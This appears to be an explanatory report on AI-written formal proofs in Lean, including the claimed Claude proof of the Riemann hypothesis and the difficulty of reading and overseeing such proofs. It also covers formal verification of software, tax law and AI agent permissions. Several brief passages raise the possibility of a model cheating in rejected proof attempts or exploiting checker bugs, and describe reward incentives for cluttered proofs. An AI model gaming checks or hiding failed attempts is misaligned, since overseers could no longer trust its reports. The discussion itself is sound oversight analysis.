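A Lean file does not record failed attempts, the sources the model used or the help it received. OpenAI separately disclosed that it posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant enough. But it did not publish the prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups of related results.

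OpenAI said it had produced nearly every paper by giving one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat such claims as unverified until other people can run the model. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problems the model handles badly.

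A valid proof also doesn't show where its ideas came from. In a dispute over another OpenAI result, about groups, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio pointed to two earlier papers, written by people, that had made important progress. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's initial press release seemed to ignore them, although Fournier-Facio acknowledged that the company's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in the paper itself. Settling such a dispute requires knowledge of the literature and, ideally, of the text the model had processed.

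Even a developer that stores the whole chain of thought may be missing reasoning that took place only in the model's vectors.

### Whether checking the statement is enough

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that people need to check only the statement of a machine-checked theorem. Models write faster than anyone can read, so oversight that relies on people reading everything will fail. But a theorem's statement can be much shorter than its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, though most people cannot follow its proof. If the kernel checks the proof, a person only has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant. Miranda regards this as a form of *scalable oversight*, meaning supervision that still works when a system produces more than its supervisors can review.

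Machine checking saves readers work even when the statement is long. For the classification of finite simple groups, a careful reader would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, but could skip the proof entirely. That is a lot of reading, but only about 2% of the code that the statement's file imports. Miranda concedes that translating a claim into Lean is hard, that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, and that people must understand the statement, definitions and assumptions, not just skim them.

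The usual reply is that mathematicians want more than a list of true theorems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports doubts about whether AI-generated solutions are clear enough for others to understand the reasoning and build on it. How much this matters depends on what the theorem is for. An engineer who needs a guaranteed error bound can use the theorem without knowing why it holds, but a mathematician who wants to extend the result to a harder case needs the method, which the theorem's statement does not contain.

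The reasons in a proof can also help a reader check the statement. The one-line proof of `every_number_even` is a warning sign, because a surprising theorem shouldn't follow so easily. Anyone who asks why it is so short will soon find the misplaced 2. If a long proof never uses one of the theorem's assumptions, either the result is stronger than expected or a definition is wrong. A reader who looks only at the statement misses these clues, which are most useful when the definitions are new and few people have examined them.

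An overseer may also care more about the model than the theorem. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with work that no program can check would want to know whether it reasons carefully, reports its failures and follows instructions. A thousand valid proofs show that the model can find proofs, but not whether it also tried to cheat in attempts that the checks rejected.

Miranda's division of labour is therefore sound for deciding whether to accept a theorem, provided people have reviewed the definitions behind it. It works best for theorems whose statements use only established parts of Mathlib. When a statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, checking it becomes a substantial project, and the overseer has good reason to look at the proof as well.

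## Whether people can read machine-written Lean proofs

A proof can pass every check and still be too hard for an overseer to follow. A text is *readable* when a trained person can follow it in reasonable time. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 is the most important test of readability so far, because the Lean code came first and no accepted prose proof existed.

### A proof without a paper

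In 1859, the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …,

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all its other zeros have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how irregularly the primes are distributed. If the hypothesis holds, the best simple estimate for the number of primes up to *x* is off by at most about √*x*, apart from a logarithmic factor. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the square root of a trillion is only a million.

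On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. The archive had 175,187 files and about 17.4 million lines. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it and found no comments. Reading it at ten seconds per line would take 24 years of full-time work.

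The code proves five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the same claim for Dirichlet *L*-functions. Mathematicians use these functions to study the primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37 and so on, just as they use the zeta function to study all primes.

The note describes the argument only in fragments. Alpöge traces it to Stepanov's method, which mathematicians use to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for curves. The method constructs a polynomial with a repeated zero at every point being counted. If the polynomial has degree *D* and a zero repeated *m* times at each of *N* points, then *N* is at most *D*/*m*. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating one through a chain of constructions called theta lifts.

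Experts could understand little of this. One told Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Several publications repeated his claim that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he explained on 23 November was a joke (Techno-Science, 2026). In WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, he concedes that the Lean code contains a lot of obvious junk, but points out that it compiles.

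### Accepted within a day

Mathematicians started checking the code at once. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the results as they came in. By late evening on the day of the announcement, every file had compiled, the five theorems depended only on Lean's standard axioms, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. The verified checker con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads.

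Some checkers stopped before they had accepted or rejected the proof. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that shipped with Lean did not support one kind of definition in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche. Another checker, lean4lean, hit its step limit on five files and accepted them after he raised the limit. None of the checkers found an error.

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and answered all four of Buzzard's questions in its favour. Dozens of people had compiled the code by then. The communities also looked forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas, so they had accepted the theorem before anyone could explain why it was true.

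Other people could also use the theorem without understanding its proof. Maier reports that combining it with an existing formalization yielded Robin's inequality. Under this inequality, the sum of the divisors of *n* is less than *e*<sup>*γ*</sup> *n* log log *n* for every whole number *n* above 5,040, where *e*<sup>*γ*</sup> is about 1.78. Mathematicians already knew that the inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so deriving it required only the statement of the new theorem.

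### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions produced with Claude. One is meant to be compact and the other readable. Both prove the same five theorems as the original. The larger line counts below come from heise online's *Riemann hypothesis* and include comments and blank lines.

| Version | Lines of code | With comments and blank lines | Reading time at ten seconds per line of code |
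|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 million | – | 24 years |
| Readable | 300,000 | 477,000 | 5 months |
| Compact | 76,000 | 113,000 | 5 weeks |

The compact version is about 229 times shorter than the original. As heise online reports, the revision involved more than cleaning up the code.

A program can delete unused theorems, but a theorem counts as unused only if nothing that leads to the final result cites it. If two files prove the same lemma in different ways and later theorems cite both versions, the program keeps both. To remove one, somebody has to notice that they are equivalent and redirect the citations. Similarly, if a proof takes a long detour, every line of the detour is in use, and only a new argument can replace it.

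The readable version has more commentary than the compact one and four times as much code, probably because it spells out steps that the compact version combines. Claude wrote both the code and the explanations, according to heise online, but Lean checks only the code.

Because the code had changed so much, the earlier checks did not apply to the new versions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a new check of the compact version, completed on 26 November. All 794 files compiled, and a comparison confirmed that the five statements were the intended ones. Six kernels accepted the proof in a five-hour run.

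### Explaining the proof in prose

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also began writing a guide to the proof with help from three AI systems, Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide covers only the zeta function and uses the language of classical number theory.

Its argument starts from an inequality, (M), which gives an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from (M) and two further estimates, and it proves those estimates from published theorems. It doesn't prove (M). Instead, it shows that (M) follows from thirteen numbered hypotheses and leaves all thirteen unproved. In outline, a reader can therefore follow this much:

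thirteen hypotheses → (M) → Riemann hypothesis.

The proofs missing from the guide concern the hardest part of the argument, so its readers still have to take that part on trust. These gaps in the explanation don't cast doubt on the theorem, which the Lean code proves without extra assumptions.

Longer explanations followed within days. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Rubinstein published a 15-step analysis that connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One of its central ideas is a tension between divisibility and size. As a simple illustration, a positive whole number divisible by 2<sup>20</sup> must be at least 1,048,576, so if a whole number is divisible by 2<sup>20</sup> and lies between 0 and a million, it must be 0.

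The rh-lean-roadmap project released a 1,687-page explanation, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki released a 1,155-page one. Both let readers follow the argument step by step and compare it with the Lean code. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, had told WIRED that a joint effort could bring a human-readable version below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000.

These lengths also show how wasteful the original code was. At 40 lines a page, Naskręcki's version has about 46,000 lines. The original Lean code is nearly 400 times as long, whereas a formal proof is typically around four times as long as its informal counterpart (a ratio called the de Bruijn factor). The compact version is less than twice as long as Naskręcki's. The comparison is rough because lines differ in length and nobody knows how long a good prose proof will eventually be.

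AI systems did much of the work on both long versions, and no independent person has fully reviewed them. They could contain mistakes that aren't in the Lean proof, or describe a different argument from it, as happened with OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem. Links to the code make such mistakes easier to find.

An earlier AI result was much easier for people to understand. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker claim that keeps the zeros a fixed distance away from the line with real part 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked the proof within two weeks. It came as a paper, and many of its ideas were familiar. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that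 it combined things people had already toyed with, while the new proof looked completely different to him at first glance. Part of the difficulty of reading the new proof therefore comes from its mathematics and would remain whatever language it was written in.

### What a reward for acceptance leaves out

When training scores an accepted proof 1 and a rejected one 0, a tidy ten-line proof gets the same score as a tangled one of ten thousand lines. The model gains nothing by explaining a step or removing a useless lemma. Leaving in clutter may even help, since trying several routes raises the chance that one of them works. Anthropic hasn't described Claude's training in enough detail to show how much this incentive contributed to the Riemann code, but it applies to any model trained this way.

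A developer could penalize length, but the penalty would need careful tuning. At 0.001 points per line, an accepted ten-line proof would score 0.99 and a 500-line proof would score 0.5. A valid 1,500-line proof would score −0.5, less than a failed attempt, so training would discourage the model from proving hard theorems.

Developers can also leave a Lean proof untidy and simplify it later. Any change to a long prose proof may introduce an error, so a careful reader has to recheck the changed parts. In Lean, a person or a model can try a thousand simplifications and keep the ones that compile, without understanding the whole proof. Because this check is quick, an unreliable editor is acceptable for the same reason as an unreliable prover.

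Lean's kernel checks only whether a proof is valid, so it accepts a valid rewrite even if the rewrite replaces a clear argument with an obscure one. An editor who wants a readable proof needs another way to check that it is clear.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from September 2026, was almost as long as the original Riemann proof, but mathematicians did not need to read it to understand why the theorem holds. They could read the 1995 exposition that Claude followed, in which Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor explain Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s.

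The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents, copies of the model working in parallel, wrote the code in eleven days. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them (about 97%) in the final proof, so unused theorems probably account for little of the code's length.

Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code and looked for signs of cheating. He had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the roughly 100 lines it found, which only set up a convenient tactic. He concluded that Claude was very unlikely to have exploited a bug.

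Buzzard, quoted in a Hacker News discussion (jlebar, 2026), thought the formal proof showed a great deal about autoformalization but almost nothing about mathematics. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was right, and in his view the formal version "just faithfully follows the early literature". But he concluded that autoformalization now produced work robust enough for others to build on.

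His own project includes a document that lets people explore the modern version of the argument. Claude's proof doesn't provide one, and he doubted that Anthropic would write it. He is also adding the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, where reviewers read every contribution. Claude's 13 million lines can't go into Mathlib as they stand. The library doesn't accept reviews by AI, and human reviewers are reluctant to take on AI-generated code because most of it is poor. About 3,000 proposed changes were already open. Models can now produce formal proofs much faster than people can review them for a shared library.

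The project is also evidence that readable text can help the models themselves. In the first attempt, the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that shows how the theorems depend on one another, keeps statements apart from proofs, and stores a plain-language description of each statement. An agent could search these descriptions for a result it needed instead of proving it again. Anthropic also changed the software that ran the agents, so the descriptions may account for only part of the improvement. Still, when many agents share a project, each can use text that explains what the others have done, a need that rewarding single proofs doesn't create.

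### Whether shorter means clearer

Researchers had trained models to shorten proofs before the Riemann code appeared. ProofOptimizer, which Alex Gu and colleagues presented in 2025, is a model with seven billion parameters that rewrites Lean proofs. It was trained without human examples of shortened proofs. The model proposed shorter versions, Lean checked them, and the model trained on the successful ones. In use, it shortens a proof repeatedly, starting each time from the shortest valid version so far.

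ProofOptimizer shortened machine-written proofs by 87% on miniF2F, by 57% on PutnamBench, and by 49% on the proofs that ByteDance's Seed-Prover wrote for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The shorter proofs also took less time to check, and a prover trained on them did better than one trained on the originals. Developers therefore have a reason to shorten proofs even if no one will read them.

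Whether people benefit is less certain. The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even has this very short proof:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) : IsEven a → IsEven b → IsEven (a + b) :=
  fun ⟨k, hk⟩ ⟨m, hm⟩ => ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The one-line proof contains the same idea as the version with four tactics, but a beginner would find it harder to follow. The symbols ⟨ and ⟩ unpack the assumptions on the left of the arrow and build the conclusion on the right. A reader can't tell from the line what `omega` proves.

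Nobody can read a proof of 17 million lines, whatever its style, so almost any large cut helps the reader at first. Once a proof is short enough to read, further cuts may remove the steps that explain it. The people who shortened the Riemann proof seem to have taken this into account, since their readable version is four times as long as their compact one.

ImProver, which Riyaz Ahuja, Jeremy Avigad and colleagues presented in 2024, uses a language model to rewrite Lean proofs according to an aim the user chooses, such as making them shorter or more readable. It shows the model the goal states between tactics, which a Lean file doesn't normally contain. It measures readability by the share of tactics that explicitly state an intermediate claim. Making a proof more readable in this sense often conflicts with making it shorter, because stating a claim takes space.

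### Stating every intermediate claim

Most Lean proofs are *tactic scripts*, lists of commands. Reading one is like reading the moves of a chess game without a board. A strong player can work out the positions in her head, but most people need to see them. Readers therefore usually open the script in an editor and look at the goal state after each line.

In a *declarative* proof, the author writes the intermediate claims into the text. Two older proof languages, Mizar and Isabelle's Isar, encourage this style, and Lean permits it. The even-number theorem could look like this:

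```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exists k + m
  calc
    a + b = 2 * k + 2 * m := by rw [hk, hm]
    _ = 2 * (k + m) := by omega
```

The word `calc` starts a chain of equations, and `_` stands for the right-hand side of the line before. Anyone who knows algebra can read the chain on paper and see that *a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), which is the prose proof. They can ignore everything after `by`, which only gives Lean the justification for each equation.

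The declarative style puts more of the explanation where the kernel can check it. Lean doesn't check a comment such as "the sum is twice *k* + *m*", but it requires a proof of the corresponding line in the `calc` block. The style also makes proofs easier to repair. If a new version of Lean changes `omega` and breaks the proof, the error appears next to the equation that needs a new justification, and a person or model can fix that line without reconstructing the rest.

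Declarative proofs are longer, so a model has to write more tokens for each attempt. They can also be unclear, because an author can state many true claims that don't matter, like the unused claim about *a* · *b* = *b* · *a* in the earlier misleading proof. A model trained to raise ImProver's readability score could learn to add such claims, because the score counts claims whether or not the proof needs them.

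A more direct test would give trained readers different versions of the same proof and limited time to say where it uses each assumption, or to adapt it to a slightly different theorem. Such tests are slow and expensive, but they would measure the kind of readability an overseer needs.

### Looking up every term

Supporters of formal mathematics argue that a Lean proof can be easier to explore than a prose proof. A research paper may use a symbol defined twenty pages earlier, or rely on "a standard argument" that only specialists know. A Lean editor can display the definition of every symbol and the justification for every step. A reader who doubts a lemma can open its proof, then the proofs of the lemmas it cites, and so on.

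Some tools are built to help people read Lean proofs. A website by Naskręcki (2026) presents machine-checked proofs in arithmetic and lets readers trace each dependency, inspect each tactic and switch between exact formulas and more familiar notation, all without installing Lean. Language models can also help by explaining lemmas. The model works from the exact Lean text, and readers can compare its explanation with that text.

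In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to formalize a difficult theorem of his because he still had small doubts about its proof. Johan Commelin led the team that finished the work in 2022. The team simplified part of the argument before they fully understood all of it, and Scholze described Lean as an assistant for finding a way through the proof. However, people wrote that code, and they could ask Scholze about the ideas.

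Looking up terms also mainly helps with local questions. A reader can find out what a lemma states and which others it depends on, but not which of 819,000 lemmas contain the main ideas. If each lemma cites five others, following every citation for ten levels could take almost ten million lookups, though many would lead to the same lemmas. In a good mathematical paper, the author saves readers this work by explaining what is routine and what is new, but Lean doesn't require an author to do so.

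### A proof that nobody understands

Some mathematicians were angry about the Riemann release. Andrew Granville called it "garbled" and said Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible explanation first. Maksym Radziwiłł objected that mathematics is about why something is true, and that the release didn't explain this at all. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects these reactions from several newspapers and magazines. James Maynard was more hopeful and thought the result could rank among the greatest in mathematics once people understood it.

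De Toffoli and Duede make the philosophical case against such proofs in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable. A reader who understands a proof can check it herself instead of taking the theorem on trust, and she learns ideas that she can pass on and use elsewhere. A formal proof can be valid without giving anyone this understanding.

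A reader who runs con-leche on the Riemann proof has to trust her computer and the checker, but not Alpöge, Claude or Sutherland. People have disputed whether this is enough since 1977, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the Four Colour Theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. The computer checked more than a thousand configurations, too many for a person to check.

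Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, set out two conditions that philosophers have proposed in this debate:

- A proof is *surveyable* if a person can grasp and verify it as a whole.
- A proof is *transferable* if considering its steps is enough to convince a relevant expert.

The original Riemann code was transferable in principle, because every step was there to consider, but it was not surveyable, because no expert could consider them all in practice. Tanswell and Berg also explain why requiring surveyability may be too strict. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages across many publications, and no single person can survey it either, yet mathematicians generally accept it. But the classification had authors who understood their own parts, and it was not clear that the Riemann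 proof did when it appeared.

Tanswell and Berg go further and argue that proofs by language models can never provide properly mathematical justification, even when a machine verifies them. One of their reasons is that nobody can be sure a model has the same concepts as human mathematicians. This worry is serious for a proof in English, but it has less force against the Riemann theorem in Lean, because people wrote Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis and the kernel applies that definition whatever concepts Claude may have. Their point about understanding doesn't depend on this argument and still holds.

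A second proof, announced the same day, had the opposite strengths. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for almost twelve years without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes his proof as a 900-page draft that other mathematicians were still working through. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, which reproduces a New York Times report, quotes Masullo as saying the draft was in no state to submit. His former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford University, considered the proof credible and without major gaps. Conrad also called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand.

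Experts may need months to decide whether Masullo's argument is right, although he can explain it. They may also need months to work out the argument in Alpöge's Lean code, which passed its checks within a day. The Lean proof is clearly more useful to someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true, but a number theorist looking for new methods may learn more from Masullo's draft, even if it contains a mistake. A successful computer check alone doesn't earn the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

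However, it may be possible to build on a proof before people understand it. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the Riemann proof's method to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. An independent check a day later confirmed that the new code compiled and relied on exactly three declared assumptions, which stand for theorems from the literature. Root.cz notes that somebody still has to confirm that these assumptions match the published theorems. If they do, the method will have produced a further result nine days after the Riemann proof's release, while the first complete prose accounts were still waiting for human review.

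## Whether the same conditions hold outside mathematics

Outside mathematics, people often have nothing as precise as a published theorem to compare a formal statement with.

Lean works well in mathematics partly because of five conditions. Three help models use it: a sound check, informative feedback and a stock of text to learn from. The other two help people inspect the results: agreed definitions and short statements that people can judge. Outside mathematics, software comes closest to meeting these conditions, followed by written rules.

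### Software

Lean is also a programming language, so a programmer can write a program in it and prove theorems about the program in the same file. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura describes an experiment by his colleague Kim Morrison with zlib, a C library that many programs use to compress data. Claude wrote a Lean version with little human guidance, ran the library's existing tests on it and then proved theorems about it. According to de Moura, Claude had no special training in theorem proving.

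The main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing the result gives back the original, at every compression level, for any data smaller than about a gigabyte. The size limit is a by-product of how Claude built the proof, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. When he wrote in February 2026, a faster version and a proof that it gives the same results were still in progress.

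Most people can judge a theorem like this, but two functions that did nothing to the data would also satisfy it. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be any smaller, or other programs to be able to read it. Evidence for those properties has to come from the tests and from other theorems.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports a later attempt to break the library. A Claude agent set up more than 105 million test runs, many on malformed files, and found no memory errors in the verified code. It found two bugs elsewhere. The part that unpacks archives, which nobody had verified, crashed on a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on. If a program tried to allocate an extremely large array, the runtime could reserve about 23 bytes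 and then write past the end of them. The kernel could not have caught either bug, because no theorem covered that code.

Most existing software is in other languages. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe a way to verify programs written in Rust, a language popular for security-critical code:

1. A translation program turns the Rust code into Lean.
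2. People write a specification, sometimes by linking the code to a definition in a library of formal cryptography.
3. People and AI provers prove that the code meets the specification.
4. The kernel checks every proof.

They applied it to cryptographic code that lets a computer prove it ran a program correctly, so others don't have to rerun it. Their strongest result is that a Rust function computes exactly what the cryptography library defines, and that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows if the inputs stay within stated limits.

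The AI provers' documented share of the work is small. Aleph Prover proved two theorems about a function that sets how far one round of a cryptographic test may shrink the data. It proved that the function's answer never exceeds a fixed maximum and never goes past the final size. The formal version of the second theorem covers only rounds in which no further input is due, a restriction that a reader of the English description would miss. The bound also appears to hold when further input is due, but this theorem doesn't prove it. Klaus and colleagues' summary table lists six theorems about the function as proved, yet they write that four still contain the placeholder `sorry`.

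In informal trials, the AI provers also did well on simple arithmetic and on following a program through its branches. People had to choose the specifications, prove the harder algebraic identities and find loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. The translation program could not handle the production code, so the team rewrote the code's mathematical core in simpler Rust and verified that version. Klaus and colleagues consider the two versions equivalent, but the Lean proof covers only the simpler one.

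Models have contributed much more to other projects. De Moura's lecture slides report that Ilya Sergey's group verified a safety checker for Move, a language for blockchain programs, in 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. The result has 39,000 lines. People still had to supply the new proof strategies.

A specification for a large program can itself be long. De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct, then having a model write a fast one and prove that both give the same results. People then need to judge only the slow program. Amazon's Cedar, a language for access rules, has a Lean version about a tenth the size of the production code. About 100 million random tests compare the two versions every night, in place of an equivalence proof.

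Models can learn from far more program code than Lean proofs, but little of that code has a formal specification. Agreed definitions exist where there is a published standard, such as the one for zlib's file format. De Moura concedes that zlib is simpler than a database or a distributed system.

### Tax forms, statutes and permissions

If a model translates a law into formal rules, a program can check what follows from those rules but not whether they match the law. The best evidence on how often such translations go wrong comes from *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026), in which models turned US tax forms and their instructions into programs, with one function for each cell of a form. The Lean version has more than 10,000 lines.

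The models could correct their programs using tax returns with known results. In self-debugging, a model saw what had gone wrong and revised the program as it liked. In cell-by-cell repair, it rewrote only the functions whose results were wrong. Han and colleagues then tested the programs on new returns written by accountants. The table gives the share of 2025 returns with every cell correct:

| Model | Without a program | First program | After self-debugging | After cell-by-cell repair |
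|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.0% | 52.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.0% | 55.0% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.0% | 62.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Writing a program helped every model tested both ways, although the first column appears, from its percentages, to be based on 50 returns and the others on 40. Feedback on single cells, which resembles Lean's error messages, made the biggest difference for GPT-5.5. Three stronger models did better when they could revise the whole program.

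A program that passes such tests can still be wrong for some taxpayers. The test returns exercised only about 73% of the branches in the tax calculation. Han and colleagues therefore picked 50 cells at random and compared Claude Opus 5.5's version of each with a human-written reference. For each cell, Claude Code either proved that the two versions always agree or found an input on which they differ. The versions agreed for 43 cells. For six, the model's version was wrong, an error rate of 12%, though with only 50 cells the true rate could easily be half or double that. For the remaining cell, the reference wrongly gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

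Most laws don't come with worked examples. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a substitute on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translates each rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They were equivalent for 45–67% of the rules at first and for 79–95% after targeted repairs, depending on the model and the area of law.

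These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. If a model drops a condition in its first translation, the English version lacks it too, and the second translation will agree with the first. A small language model that compared the English texts classified about 16% of the rules that had passed as unrelated to the original or contradicting it, although its classifications are also unreliable. Exceptions commonly caused failures because the second translation could reverse their meaning.

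*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) does report accuracy, but for only 20 traffic rules. A model translated 12 of them correctly when asked to translate them directly into the logic programming language Prolog. When the prompt made it first identify who does what in which situation, it translated 15 correctly, which is still a 25% error rate.

Translations of mathematics into Lean go wrong too. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) describes a review of 145 rejected translations, of which 132 contained real errors. Some errors were obvious, such as a statement that would be true whatever the theorem was about. But mathematicians can usually agree on the correct translation of a theorem, while lawyers often disagree about how to translate a legal rule. For example, the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, requires some actions "without undue delay", which a program can check only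 if it is given a number of hours or a person decides what counts as undue.

Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, found that models handled rules with explicit conditions well but did badly on rights without exceptions, narrow exceptions, and duties that someone breaks by doing nothing. Most of these errors came from the choice of what to represent, so the resulting rules could be logically consistent but legally wrong. Models also have plenty of legal prose to learn from, but few laws paired with correct formal versions.

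Developers have also begun to use formal rules to control AI agents. Before an agent acts, a separate program checks whether the rules permit the action. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro translate an 88-rule policy for handling medical records into Cedar. Earlier researchers had written formal versions of 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues used an automatic check to find contradictions and rules that could never apply, and a second model to assess whether the translation kept the policy's meaning.

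With the agent's default tools, the Cedar rules stopped every task in which the agent tried to change a record, 34 of them manipulated and 89 ordinary. The agent may have broken the policy each time, since two of the rules that applied most often required it to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before making a change. But a mistranslated policy that banned all changes would have stopped the same tasks. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protection that is too strict.

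*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that a written policy and its formal version should agree on every decision, but concedes that nobody can check this directly because ordinary language is ambiguous. One precaution is to have the model only fill in a fixed template, which an ordinary program then turns into a policy, as in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026). This prevents badly formed rules, but the model can still fill in the template wrongly.

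*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests showing users a readable list of permissions to approve or narrow before the agent starts. That works for a few rules but is much harder for a body of law, where one rule can depend on definitions and exceptions in many others. The logical vocabulary for the Texas rules alone had close to 200 terms.

### The physical and social world

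Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by at least 8 metres per second every second. It then stops within

20<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

Lean can check a proof that a car travelling at 20 metres per second will stop within a certain distance if its brakes slow it at an assumed rate. On ice, the brakes may slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, in which case it needs 100 metres to stop. The theorem is still true, but its assumption about the brakes doesn't hold. The calculation also leaves out the driver's reaction time, and one second of that adds 20 metres.

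In mathematics, a definition settles what the theorem is about, but a formal description of a car can only be more or less accurate, and the kernel cannot check it against the real car. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which an early 2024 model had to translate a rule about a satellite and the International Space Station into code. The program ran without an error, but it used a function that measures distance along the Earth's surface, which gives zero for a point on the ground and a point 400 kilometres directly above it.

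Social terms such as "harm" add a further problem because people disagree about what they should cover, whereas physical quantities such as speed have agreed definitions and units. In official statistics, for example, someone who has given up looking for work usually doesn't count as unemployed. A policy can therefore lower the official unemployment rate by discouraging people from looking, and a valid proof that it reduces unemployment would be misleading.

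In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to make such assumptions explicit. Under its plan, experts write a *world model*, which describes part of the world, such as an electricity grid, in a formal language. They also write a *safety specification*, which states what must not happen, such as a blackout. An AI system then proposes a way to run the grid, with a proof that the risk of violating the specification stays below an agreed limit. A program checks the proof before anyone uses the proposal.

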